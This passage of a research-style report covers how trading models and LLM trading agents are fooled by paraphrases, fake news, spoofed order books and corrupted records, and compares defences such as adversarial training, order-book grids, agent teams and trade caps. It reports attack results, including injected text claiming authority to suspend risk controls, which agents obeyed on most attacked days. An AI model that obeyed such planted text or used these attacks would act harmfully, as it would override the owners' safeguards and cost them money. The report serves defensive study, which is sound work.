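| 2 and 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training slightly favours the weights 2 and 1, which fail when the cue changes. Adversarial training strongly favours 0.5 and 2, which still give the right answer. A consistency penalty also strongly favours 0.5 and 2, because reversing the cue changes the score by only 1 with those weights, compared with 4 with the weights 2 and 1. The squared differences are therefore 1 and 16.

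The gradient penalty is lower for the wrong pair of weights, at about 0.011 for 2 and 1 compared with 0.024 for 0.5 and 2, because it penalises sensitivity to the meaning as much as sensitivity to the cue. Applying it to the cue alone would solve the problem in this example. A real sentiment model has no separate input for meaning, so its owner could not easily do the same.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a similar formula for paraphrases, in which the margin shrinks by an amount that depends on how far a small rewording can push the embedding towards another label. When they tested FinBERT, the largest possible squared movement in any direction was typically 30 or 110 times the largest in the direction that affects the label, depending on how they modelled rewording. Penalising every movement of FinBERT's embedding would therefore mostly suppress harmless movements, so penalising changes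 in the label probabilities seems more sensible.

### An early use in stock prediction

*Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied adversarial training to forecasts of whether a share would rise or fall the next day. The researchers wanted better forecasts, not protection from attackers. Because share prices change constantly, they treated each recorded price as one of many the market could have produced. They hoped training on slightly altered examples would stop the model from memorising chance patterns in past data.

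The model was a recurrent neural network that read 11 features of recent price trends. Altering these features for every day in the sequence would have made training slow, so the researchers instead altered the values the network computes just before its final, linear step. They added the loss on the altered examples, multiplied by β, to the loss on the genuine ones.

The earlier derivation applies to that linear step, except that Feng and colleagues limited the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of the change in each number. The margin therefore falls by the limit multiplied by the length of the weight vector.

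| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, random changes | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 US stocks, 2014–2015 | 54.90% | 55.08% | 57.20% |
| 50 US stocks, 2007–2016 | 51.94% | 52.43% | 53.05% |

Gains of one or two percentage points can matter in trading, but the tests left out days when the price moved by less than about 0.5%, and a trader can't identify those days in advance. The larger gain was also measured over only three months.

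Feng and colleagues also attacked both versions of the model, and the relative drop in accuracy was about four times as large with ordinary training as with adversarial training. This is weak evidence of protection against false prices, because the attack changed the model's internal numbers directly, which an outsider normally cannot do. The researchers also chose the size of the training changes that gave the best forecasts on separate validation data. A defender may need larger changes, even if they make the forecasts worse.

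### What happens to accuracy under attack?

Nehemya and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy when they retrained a price model to resist their fixed attack pattern. With altered examples making up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to about 70%. Accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%.

Both changes are larger than they look. The original models predicted a rise about half the time without any attack, so a 50% success rate would mean the attack had no effect. Similarly, 50% accuracy would mean the models had no forecasting skill, because guessing would do as well. Retraining therefore removed roughly half of the attack's effect and half of the models' forecasting skill.

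Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the original model is right 70% of the time on clean data and 50% on altered data, where it nearly always predicts a rise. Suppose, generously, that the retrained model is right 60% of the time on both. The two models are equally accurate only when half the data is altered. If attacks are rarer, the original model makes fewer mistakes, but retraining could still be worthwhile if an attacker strikes when the system is about to place its largest orders.

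In the clearest recent test on financial text, part of their work on fluent attacks, Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary FinBERT with an adversarially trained version on the Financial PhraseBank.

| Attack | Success against ordinary FinBERT | Success against adversarially trained FinBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Adding a computed string of tokens | 75.4% | 40.0% |
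| Adding natural-sounding text | 92.5% | 75.0% |

Adversarial training reduced the success of all three attacks more than a filter for improbable text or a separate attack detector did. But it prevented less than a fifth of the most effective attack's successes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training would need to include this kind of attack to defend against it. The comparison covers only attack success, so it doesn't show whether the training made the model less accurate at labelling ordinary news.

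There is even less evidence about defences against the paraphrase attack on FinBERT and FinGPT. According to tommijohnsen's review, Leippold and Turetken propose fine-tuning the models on successful paraphrases, but the review reports no test of the idea. There also seems to be no published test of a consistency penalty on financial news.

### Training against one attack and facing another

The most systematic recent test in finance comes from lending. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used data on about 396,000 loans to predict which borrowers would repay. They altered only details that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income and debt, and tested every combination of training method and attack.

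The table shows results for logistic regression, a linear model. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The gradient attack moves each changeable number by a fixed amount in the most harmful direction, as in the derivation above. The minimal attack looks for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction. The random attack replaces some values with extreme ones.

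| Training data | No attack | Gradient attack | Minimal attack | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| With gradient attacks | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
| With random attacks | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| With a mixture | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |

Training on gradient attacks barely affected the score on unaltered data and helped against the minimal attack, but it gave no protection against random extreme values. Training on a mixture didn't help logistic regression against them either, though it slightly helped the study's two neural networks.

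The 0.947 is suspicious because the model did better under attack than on unaltered data. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the inputs by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The original model correctly classified the same share of repaid loans with and without the gradient attack, so the attack probably altered only the defaults. The alteration would then have revealed which borrowers defaulted.

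Sentiment training could go wrong in the same way. If a developer added look-alike letters only to bad-news headlines, the model could learn that strange letters mean bad news. It would do well on a test built the same way but misread a good-news headline that an attacker had altered. The developer should alter good and bad news equally often, and test the model on changes that differ in size and kind from those used in training.

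Baviskar's study of credit data also suggests that adversarial training can help without major drawbacks. Small changes reduced a neural network's score on the same scale from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised the expected loss on the loan portfolio by about 5%. Adversarial training recovered much of the lost performance, but made the predicted probabilities of default slightly less accurate.

These credit results may be too optimistic for trading. Income and debt predict repayment fairly well, so a credit model can rely less on one manipulated detail and still have useful information. A model that forecasts prices five minutes ahead has a much weaker signal, which may be one reason why Nehemya and colleagues saw such a large drop in accuracy.

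### Which changes does the training miss?

A developer can list the Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, but not every paraphrase of a sentence. Ten independent ways to reword a sentence, with three options for each, would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari argue mathematically that the number of examples needed to cover the possible rewordings grows exponentially with the number of independent ways to reword a sentence.

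Their full search found a paraphrase that changed FinBERT's label for 39% of sentences. With four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence, they found one for only about 11%, and with 25 they found one for 31%. A developer who trained on four random paraphrases per sentence would therefore miss most of the known weaknesses. Adversarial training would make better use of a limited number by choosing the paraphrases that most change the model's output, but the developer would have to repeat the search as the model's weights changed.

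A trained model also stays the same while markets and language change. Nehemya and colleagues concluded that a defender would have to retrain their attack detectors every few weeks, and a hardened forecasting model might need similar upkeep. If many funds adopted a model that no longer misread "fell", companies that test their statements on sentiment software would look for another word that it misread.

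Attackers who know about a defence can design their attack around it, and researchers have defeated many published defences this way. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety against new ones. A stronger test would give the attacker the hardened model and let them search for new attacks against it.

Many owners of trading agents can't use these methods because they pay for access to a large language model whose provider controls its training objective. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, which could include paraphrases, but the provider may later withdraw or replace that model. An owner who runs an open model has more control but has to pay for the training.

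### When a model becomes too steady

Training against too wide a range of changes can produce a model that is perfectly robust because it gives the same answer to everything. In the two-feature example, suppose the developer allowed both the cue and the meaning to change by 2, while still treating the original label as correct. With positive weights c and m on the cue and the meaning, the ordinary margin is c + m, and the worst-case margin is c + m − 2(c + m) = −(c + m). The best training can do is set both weights to zero, so the model gives every headline a score of zero and never trades.

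When a language model writes the paraphrases, training can accidentally treat opposite facts as equivalent. Suppose 95 of 100 training pairs reverse only the cue, and the other five reverse only the meaning, as when "profit rose" becomes "profit did not rise". The average consistency penalty is then 0.95 × (2c)² + 0.05 × (2m)², or 3.8c² + 0.2m². The penalty still falls mainly on the cue, so a few scattered mistakes do little harm here. But if most of the mistakes involved one kind of news, such as profit warnings, the trading model could learn to ignore real changes in that news.

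The conflict is more direct for prices. If a model must give the same forecast whenever any price moves by up to 0.2 cents, it must also ignore genuine movements of that size, because genuine and manipulated movements reach it as the same numbers. A fund that holds shares for months can probably accept this, but one that trades every few minutes may earn its profits from movements hardly larger than 0.2 cents.

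A test of a hardened trading model should measure responsiveness as well as robustness, because a model that hardly trades could pass a robustness test while failing to respond to relevant news. Testers could write two versions of each headline, one that changes the wording but keeps the facts, and one that keeps similar wording but changes a fact. The model's order should stay the same for the reworded headline and change for the other if the new fact matters.

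The changes a model is trained to resist should also match the threat model. If an attacker can only post online, training a hybrid system to resist changes in prices as well as text would make it less responsive to prices without protecting it any further from that attacker.

### Why consistency does not reveal the truth

None of these penalties trains a model to tell whether a new claim is true. A true claim and a false one can have the same wording, as in the two identical reports of a resignation at Halden. The model then gives the same output for both, so the consistency penalty is zero. A gradient penalty can't separate them either.

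Adversarial training needs a correct answer for each training example, but the text of a news report doesn't show whether the report is true. If 90 of 100 past resignation reports were true, the model would minimise its loss by giving every similar report a 90% chance of being true. That estimate is reasonable for ordinary news, but it doesn't identify the ten false reports, and an attacker can add more false reports after training ends.

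Consistency training could make a fabricated story more effective. In Wang and Saxena's small phrasing test, a false arrest report stopped working when they removed signs of urgency such as "BREAKING". A developer might treat the versions with and without "BREAKING" as paraphrases and train the agent to respond the same way to both. If the agent learned to sell in both cases, the attacker would no longer need the word. If it learned to ignore both, it would also ignore a true report of the chief executive's arrest.

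## Do richer inputs make the model harder to fool?

A developer can change a model's inputs instead of retraining it, either by rearranging the same information so that small edits disturb it less, or by adding information that could expose a false claim. Rearranging order-book data worked very well in a 2021 test, although the attack was simple. The evidence for adding information is weaker, and there seems to be no published test that directly measures whether it makes a trading model harder to fool.

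### How one share can rearrange an order book

Many forecasting models receive an order book as a list of the prices that have orders, best price first, with the number of shares on order at each. Each position in the list is called a level. Suppose a model reads the four lowest prices at which traders are offering Halden Pumps shares. Somebody then offers one share at $10.02, where there was no order before.

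| Price | Shares on offer | With the extra order | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.01 | 300 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| $10.02 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 |
| $10.03 | 500 | 500 | 2 | 3 |
| $10.04 | 200 | 200 | 3 | 4 |
| $10.05 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| $10.06 | 400 | 400 | 4 | not shown |

The new share takes level 2 and pushes each later entry back one level. The number at level 2 falls from 500 to 1, level 3 rises from 200 to 500, and level 4 falls from 400 to 200. Adding one share therefore changes the four numbers by a total of 999, and the 400 shares at $10.06 drop out of the model's input.

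A grid gives every possible price its own cell, including prices with no orders. The six cells from $10.01 to $10.06 contain 300, 0, 500, 200, 0 and 400. The new order changes only the second cell, from 0 to 1.

A neural network learns what to do with each position in its input, so it works best when a position always means the same thing. "Level 3" can be two cents from the best price at one moment and five cents away the next, whereas a position in a grid is always the same distance from the best price.

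### The 2021 tests

In *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?* (2021), Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues tried this attack on ten days of order books for five stocks on the Helsinki exchange. The models read ten levels on each side of the book and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same. The researchers trained them on genuine data, then filled empty prices behind the best buy and sell prices with minimum-size orders. This did not move the midpoint between the best two prices, so the correct answers stayed the same.

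*Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021), a longer paper by the same team, repeated the test and added two kinds of grid. One showed the number of shares at each price, and the other showed running totals, counting outwards from the midpoint. The table gives its accuracy figures, with the attack on both sides of the book. The attack changed accuracy for the grids by at most about 0.01 percentage points, so each grid has one column.

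| Model | Levels, no attack | Levels, attack | Grid, either way | Running totals, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.0% | 49.4% | 59.6% | 54.2% |
| Plain neural network | 60.1% | 50.3% | 69.5% | 71.3% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 70.7% | 57.8% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepLOB | 77.3% | 51.4% | – | – |
| Temporal convolutional network | – | – | 77.8% | 78.8% |

The shorter paper's figures for levels are within about a percentage point of these, except for DeepLOB, a network designed for order books, whose accuracy fell from 77.2% to 47.5%. Orders on only the sell side lowered it to 68.0%, and orders on only the buy side to 63.2%.

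DeepLOB scored 47.5% under attack because it almost always predicted that the price would stay about the same, which was correct in 47% of the test cases. A system trading on its forecasts would therefore mostly have stopped trading instead of making the opposite trades.

The grid raised accuracy on clean data by 4 to 9 percentage points for the three models that the researchers tested with and without it, whereas the adversarial training that Nehemya and colleagues tried made forecasts worse.

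However, the grid was almost certain to do well in this test, because adding one share to a cell hardly matters when other cells contain hundreds. The researchers used the same simple pattern of orders against every model and did not search for the orders that would harm the grid most. The models are also old and small, so the accuracy figures are out of date, although a list of levels still shifts in the same way.

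An attacker who knew about the grid could try to move its centre. Wu and colleagues centre it on the midpoint and acknowledge that a price change moves volumes into different cells. Suppose the highest buy price for Halden is $9.97 and the lowest sell price is $10.01, so the midpoint is $9.99. An order to buy one share at $9.99 raises the midpoint to $10.00, and every number in the grid moves by one cell. The 2021 attack added orders only behind the best prices, which excluded orders like this one.

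Large deceptive orders are a different problem, because a grid would record a spoofer's 50,000 shares accurately but has no way to show that the spoofer intends to cancel them. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an order's effect on predicted prices fades quickly with its distance from the best price, but that orders deep in the book can still have a significant short-term effect.

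### Better forecasts are not always safer

Lucchese, Pakkanen and Veraart (2022), in *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets*, independently developed a similar grid. They compared it with other inputs on ten Nasdaq stocks, using just over a year of data. In cases where prices were predictable, the model using the grid was among the statistically best 84% of the time, compared with 11% for the model using levels. This supports the claim that grids help forecasting, but the study did not test attacks.

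The highest figure, 89%, came from a version that used order flow, the net number of shares added at each level since the last update. When a level's price improves, the usual formula counts all the shares now at that level as new. In the Halden example, the single share at $10.02 would therefore count as 701 new shares, with 1 at level 2, 500 at level 3 and 200 at level 4. Order flow did best in the forecasting comparison, but it is exposed to the same trick as the input that did worst.

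Researchers still use all three. A 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Lin and Yang, *Representation Learning of Limit Order Book*, arranges its data by level. *StochLOB* (2026) mainly uses order flow, and *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a grid centred on the midpoint. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 attack on these newer models.

### Recording the event instead of the tone

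A sentiment score has a similar weakness to a list of levels, because changing one word can alter the whole score. For example, the earlier two-feature model scores the sentence "Halden's net loss fell from $10 million to $6 million" as −1 because of the word "fell", so the system sells on good news.

An alternative is to have a language model extract the facts into a record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
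| Company | Halden Pumps |
| Measure | Net loss |
| Earlier year | $10 million |
| Latest year | $6 million |
| Published | Today, 7:00 a.m. |
| Source | Company statement |

Ordinary code can then calculate the change in profit. A loss is a negative profit, so the change is −6 − (−10) = +4, an improvement of $4 million. If Halden had written "narrowed its net loss to $6 million from $10 million", the record and the answer would be the same, because the code never receives the word "fell". The record could also include the analysts' forecast, since a $6 million loss is bad news if they expected a loss of only $3 million.

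The attacker would then target the model that fills in the record. If awkward wording makes it swap the two years, the calculation gives −4 and the system sells after all. But a record is easier to check than a sentiment score of −0.7, because it contains figures to compare with Halden's previous annual report. That report gives a loss of $10 million, which contradicts the swapped record's figure of $6 million for the same year.

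The record also has a separate field for the source, so the publisher's name can't get lost in a summary, as may have happened in Lu and Zhang's experiment. This helps only if the news feed, rather than whoever wrote the text, fills in the field.

There seems to be no published test of such records against paraphrase attacks on trading systems. The closest design is in *When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026), where a language model reads a company's news and filings each day and returns four numbers: the share price's likely direction, the news's importance, its novelty, and how far the reports contradict each other. These are more informative than one score, but they still leave out the facts behind them.

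### Can other information expose a false report?

Some trading models combine several kinds of input. *F²Agent* (2026), for example, processes prices, trading volumes and news with separate components before predicting whether a share will rise or fall. In principle, such a model can learn to treat a dramatic headline as suspicious when the market has not reacted to it.

Suppose half of all reports that a chief executive has been arrested are true. Suppose also that the share price drops by at least 2% within ten minutes after 90% of true reports and 20% of false ones. If Halden's price has not dropped that much after ten minutes, the chance that the report is true is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. If it has, the chance is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%.

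Those numbers hold only if most traders don't fall for false reports. If thousands of agents sell as soon as they read one, the price might drop in 80% of false cases too. The chance that a report is true after a drop would then be only 53%, because the false story would itself move the price that the model uses to check it. An agent that waits ten minutes also sells at a worse price when the news is real.

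Filings are harder to influence, but they help check only claims about matters already on record, such as last year's profit, which appears in the annual report. The lack of a filing is weak evidence against a false report that an executive resigned this morning, because US companies normally have four business days to report a departure to the regulator. An attacker can choose a claim of that kind, like the false arrest reports that worked on GPT-4o when made-up indicators did not.

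Genuine news often contradicts the record as well. When Halden warns that profits will be half its earlier forecast, the warning conflicts with the company's last statement, analysts' estimates and probably the recent trend in its share price. A model that discounts all news that contradicts the record would miss some of the most important news.

A model may also receive useful information and hardly use it. Suppose the two-feature model gains a third input, +1 when the company's filings support a positive reading and −1 when they don't. With a weight of 0.5 on this input, the score for the "net loss fell" sentence is −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the system still sells. The weight would have to be above 1 to change the trade. Ordinary training may never produce such a weight if the word cue is right for most headlines.

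### More sources, more ways in

Extra sources can make a system weaker or stronger, depending on how it combines them. Each one gives an attacker another place to plant something false. Suppose a system has three sources, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing a false report on a given day. If one false report is enough to trigger a trade, the chance of a bad trade is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If two sources must agree, it is about 3%.

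The 3% is too optimistic for real news, since websites copy stories from each other. Na and colleagues also found that majority voting among three agents, one each for market data, news and social media, protected against some attacks much better than others. With GPT-4.1, making a tenth of the news articles false succeeded 0.7% of the time when the attacker wanted a sale and 44% of the time when the attacker wanted a purchase. On 45% of the days open to attack, at least one of the unaffected agents was already voting to buy, so the attacker needed only one more vote. Corrupting two of the three agents' inputs raised the success rate to 69%.

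A vote was still harder to manipulate than a single model given all the inputs. Across three kinds of attack meant to trigger a purchase, a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same inputs made the attacker's chosen decision 70% of the time, compared with 29% to 48% for four designs that divided the work. With Qwen3, the rates were 88% for the single agent and 60% to 82% for the others.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* tested a similar division of work on Apple shares in November 2021. Every version of the system received company accounts, news and social media posts, and the attacker wrote only negative posts. The table shows the change in the month's return, in percentage points, when the attacker's posts made up 15% or 75% of the posts the system read.

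| Design | GPT-4o mini, 15% | GPT-4o mini, 75% | Qwen2.5 7B, 15% | Qwen2.5 7B, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | −5.2 | −5.4 | −4.5 | −4.7 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −4.4 | −1.5 | −6.1 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Three analysts, three coordinators with different pairs of sources | +0.1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

The single agent had accounts and news that could have balanced the negative posts, but it lost about as much with false posts at 15% as at 75%. A single coordinator helped when there were few false posts, but when there were many, the Qwen version did worse than the single agent. The most resistant design had one coordinator that concentrated on accounts and news, and its forecasts barely changed under attack. An attacker who could also plant news stories would probably have influenced that coordinator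 too.

These results cover one share in one month, and Apple's price rose that month, so false bad news was costly. The attacker did not adapt to the design. Neither this study nor the one by Na and colleagues tested removing a source, so they provide evidence about how to combine inputs but not about whether adding one helps.

The simulation by Rizvani and colleagues comes closer to such a comparison. Their price-only system, which headlines could not mislead, gained 7.9%. The system that also read news still gained about 15.5% on average when look-alike letters hid one day's headlines about a company, but only about 1.5% in the worst case. Adding news created the weakness, but under most of these one-day attacks the system with news still gained more than the price-only one.

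### Useful signals in a market shock

Extra inputs can also reduce profits when there is no attacker. Yang fed the language model's numbers to a second model, which learned to trade by trial and error on data from 2023 and 2024, and tested it on 21 securities in 2025. New tariffs caused large price swings in the first half of that year, and the second half was calmer. The table shows the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, averaged over five training runs.

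| Inputs | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and technical indicators | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Also news features | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Also economic indicators | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| Also both | −0.27 | 1.04 |

The economic indicators included expected market volatility and the interest rate on government debt. In the first half of the year, the account with news features lost 16% on average, while the account with prices alone lost 5%. Yang concludes that features that predict returns in normal conditions can become noise when the market changes.

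The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The results varied so much between training runs that none of the differences in the first half of the year was statistically significant. The news features were also weak predictors, with an average correlation of between 0.01 and 0.04 with returns over the next five days in the training period. The abstract gives a figure above 0.15, which seems to come from a different measure, the average correlation divided by its variability. In a check on data from February 2025, that measure was slightly negative for the chosen prompt. The features may have contained too little information to help in either half of the year.

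The study is still a useful warning for anyone who adds inputs as a defence. A developer who tested the news features only in the calm half of 2025 would have seen an improvement and might have missed the larger losses in a crisis.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

To find out whether a new input or arrangement makes a model harder to fool, researchers should give the attacker the same budget against both versions. For an order book, that means the same amount of money and the same freedom to place orders, including between the best buy and sell prices. For text, it means the same number of posts. If the richer system also reads a source that outsiders can write to, the attacker must be able to use some of those posts there.

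The attacker should also be free to design a new attack for each version. Placing tiny orders at empty prices is a sensible way to attack levels but not a grid, so a test that uses it on both favours the grid. Tests of an event record should likewise include attempts to make the extracting model swap numbers or confuse companies, not just paraphrases that fooled FinBERT.

Both versions also need testing on clean data from calm and turbulent periods. Otherwise, a system that ignores its inputs could score better. The clean data should include true but surprising news, such as profit warnings, to measure how often a system that looks for contradictions rejects it.

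Finally, tests should use the same model with each type of input. In the 2021 tests, DeepLOB received only levels and the temporal convolutional network received only grids, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of the input from that of the network. Tests should also compare a trading system that has extra sources with a version whose extra sources contain irrelevant text. If both resist an attack equally well, the added information does not explain their resistance, and the false story may just have had less influence in a longer prompt.

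## What protects an account when the model has been fooled?

Robust training and richer inputs make a model harder to mislead, but some false reports will still get through. An owner can have other agents check a report before anyone trades on it, or set rules that limit how much a single decision can affect the account. These rules work even when nobody knows which reports are false, but they also cost money when the news is true.

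### Why a text filter is not enough

Wang and Saxena argue that the simplest defence, a filter that reads each news item and removes false ones before the agent receives them, cannot work against a well-written false report. They assume that the filter judges each item separately, using only its words, and that false reports are worded like true ones.

Suppose the filter receives 100 true and 100 false reports of chief executives' arrests, and the wording varies in the same way in both groups. A rule that blocks 80 of the false reports will also block about 80 of the true ones. If ten of the false reports contain a phrase that no true report uses, the filter can catch those ten, but it still can't separate the other 90 from true reports. The share of false reports it blocks can therefore be at most ten percentage points higher than the share of true reports it blocks.

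The assumption about wording is the easiest to doubt, because real attackers can be careless. But Wang and Saxena's false report of an arrest worked because it had a named source and signs of urgency, which are also common in genuine breaking news. An attacker can also copy an old, true report and change the company's name. The argument doesn't apply to prompt injection, since genuine news rarely contains commands to a trading program.

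A system can do better by using information from outside the text. It can look for a company announcement in the US regulator's database of filings, wait for a report from an independent outlet, or check whether the share price has reacted. But price is a poor guide once other agents have traded on the same false story, as the earlier example of the ten-minute price check showed.

Verifying the source of a claim does not establish that the claim is true. The four hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed had come from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so all four would probably have passed a check of the source's name. Requiring an official filing would be stricter, but the agent would then ignore every true report published before the company filed anything.

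### Can other agents catch the mistake?

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three teams of agents. Every version received the same market data and news and ended with the same trader.

In the chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, which reported to the trader. In the version with an aggregator, three analysts separately assessed the company's finances, its price patterns and the market's mood, and the aggregator combined their reports for the trader. In the debate, three analysts gave their views, discussed them for two rounds and passed the whole record to the trader.

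| False information | One agent | Chain | Separate analysts and aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concrete claim | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Made-up technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several made-up sources that agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| A change of mood among investors | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

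The false story appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run, so the teams did not filter it out. Wang and Saxena think the aggregator compared the story with the other analysts' assessments and gave the trader a more cautious summary.

To check that the teams were not just passive, Wang and Saxena also compared each team's decisions with those it made on clean data. By this measure, the success rates were 31% for the chain, 10% for the aggregator and 84% for the debate.

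Debate can create false confidence because the analysts all read the same story. Suppose a report is equally likely to be true or false, and an analyst endorses true reports three times as often as false ones. One endorsement raises the chance that the report is true to 75%. Three independent endorsements raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if two of the analysts only repeat the first, the chance is still 75%, and a trader that treats the three endorsements as independent will wrongly put it at 96%.

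The experiment doesn't prove that this happened. The overall attack success rate was almost the same for the debate and the single agent, so the discussion may have failed to help rather than done harm. The clearest sign of harm is that the success rate of the message with selected evidence rose from 62% to 88%.

The test was small, with eight stocks on one day, one message of each kind and five repeats. For the concrete claim, 12% corresponds to 5 of 40 runs, which could be one stock failing in all five repeats. If so, the true failure rate across stocks could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 53%. In a separate test on six stocks, a message about investors' mood changed 97% of the debate's decisions, compared with 20% in the table.

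The test also didn't include true breaking news. Wang and Saxena estimate that the aggregator blocks almost no genuine news, because it made the same decisions as the single agent on all eight stocks when the news was ordinary. Only one of those decisions was a trade. The three analysts read the same feed as the single agent, so they had no extra evidence about whether an executive had been arrested. By Wang and Saxena's argument about filters, a team that ignores most false arrest reports would probably ignore many true ones too, unless the market data already showed a reaction.

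### Other tests favour different teams

Na and colleagues concluded that no arrangement was inherently robust. The arrangement closest to the aggregator had three analysts reporting to one decision-maker. With GPT-4.1 agents and a tenth of the news articles false, the attack succeeded 5.6% of the time when the attacker wanted a sale and 23.6% when the attacker wanted a purchase.

These rates fell to 1.7% and 14.2% when the analysts could revise their reports after reading each other's. With Qwen3, however, the same change raised the success rate for sales from 16.7% to 29.0%. Whether discussion between agents helps or spreads the error may therefore depend on the model.

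The designs rank differently by financial results. Without an attack, majority voting did best of the four, earning 12.3 percentage points more than buying and holding the same assets. False news aimed at purchases cut that advantage to 0.3 points. The design with a single decision-maker fell from 5.4 points to 1.4, so it finished slightly ahead of the voting design under attack.

Na and colleagues also attacked agents later in the decision chain. The most effective attack added text claiming authority to suspend the risk controls to the risk manager's input. It succeeded on 96% to 99% of the days when the system would otherwise have decided differently. An outsider who can only post news can't do this, but the result is a good reason not to let one model both enforce the safety rules and make the final decision.

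*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, presented at a 2026 ICLR workshop, tested the same roles and kinds of attack on six technology stocks and found weaknesses in every role. It supports the finding that an error can spread through a team, but it does not support using any particular arrangement of roles as a defence.

The Apple experiment in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* also tested a design in which one coordinator considered only positive signals, another only negative ones, and a third combined their reports. With GPT-4o mini, the month's return was 0.5 percentage points lower when 15% of the posts were false and negative, and 1.3 points lower when 75% were. Both drops were far smaller than the single agent's.

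But a coordinator that looks only for positive signals may also stay optimistic after genuine bad news. The test covered one month of rising prices, so it could not measure the resulting losses.

### When the agent's own records are wrong

A fault inside the trading system can do more damage than false news. In TradeTrap, Yan and colleagues tested one agent that worked through fixed stages and another that chose its own tools. They changed one component at a time and tracked the effects on each agent's positions and profits.

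The worst result came from falsifying the holdings that the fixed-stage agent read before each decision. The false record always showed that the agent owned shares, so it kept selling. The account allowed short selling, so each sale increased the agent's bet on falling prices while the market rose. Its positions averaged more than six times its capital, and it lost 61% in a month instead of gaining 0.9%.

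The agent that chose its own tools kept buying one company's shares because the false record always showed that it owned none. The price happened to rise, so the agent gained 9.8% instead of 7.8%. This profit hid the fault, although at one point the agent had 63% of its portfolio in a single company's shares.

In another test, a corrupted data service reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on them and sold everything the next day after a false report that the prices had recovered. A day later, it wrongly concluded that it still owned the Apple shares and did nothing.

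An ordinary outsider could not make these changes, but they show that a safety limit depends on the accuracy of the information it uses. A limit that relied on the fixed-stage agent's false record would have let the agent keep selling, while one that checked the broker's record could have blocked sales of shares the account didn't own.

### Limiting the size of a trade

Suppose an account has $20,000 of buying power and its agent spends $16,000 on Halden shares after a good-news report, as Wang and Saxena's test agent typically did. The owner then adds a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits trading on any one unconfirmed report to 10% of buying power. This reduces the purchase to $2,000. If the report is false and the shares fall 5% after Halden denies it, the account loses $100 instead of $800.

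The cap also reduces gains from true reports. If the shares rise by 2%, the account earns $40 instead of $320.

A better rule lets the agent buy another $14,000 of shares once an independent source confirms the report. The table compares the rules for an agent that receives 18 true reports, each followed by a 2% rise, and either 2 or 10 false ones, each followed by a 5% fall. It assumes that sources confirm 15 of the true reports and none of the false ones, and that half the price rise has happened before the agent makes the larger purchase.

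| Reports | No cap | 10% cap | 10% cap, larger trade after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 true, 2 false | $4,160 | $520 | $2,620 |
| 18 true, 10 false | −$2,240 | −$280 | $1,820 |

The plain cap divides every gain and loss by eight, so it can't make a losing strategy profitable. Requiring stronger evidence for larger trades can turn a loss into a profit, because confirmation separates many of the true reports from the false ones. When attacks are rare, however, this owner earns the most with no cap.

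The limit needs to cover all unconfirmed reports about a company together. Otherwise, an attacker could publish eight false stories and still cause $16,000 of purchases.

A cap on sales is riskier for the owner. Suppose the account holds $16,000 of Halden shares and the chief executive really is arrested. If the cap allows a sale of only $2,000 and the price then falls by 20%, the remaining shares lose $2,800.

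Caps could also protect the wider market. If the 10,000 accounts in the earlier example each bought $2,000 of Halden shares instead of $16,000, their combined purchases would fall from $160 million to $20 million. By the same square-root rule, the price would rise by about 0.9% instead of 2.7%.

Wang and Saxena propose this kind of cap, and also suggest taking smaller positions when the agent is less certain about a claim. They expect owners to adopt these two measures first because both require only modest changes to existing agents.

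### Waiting or asking a person

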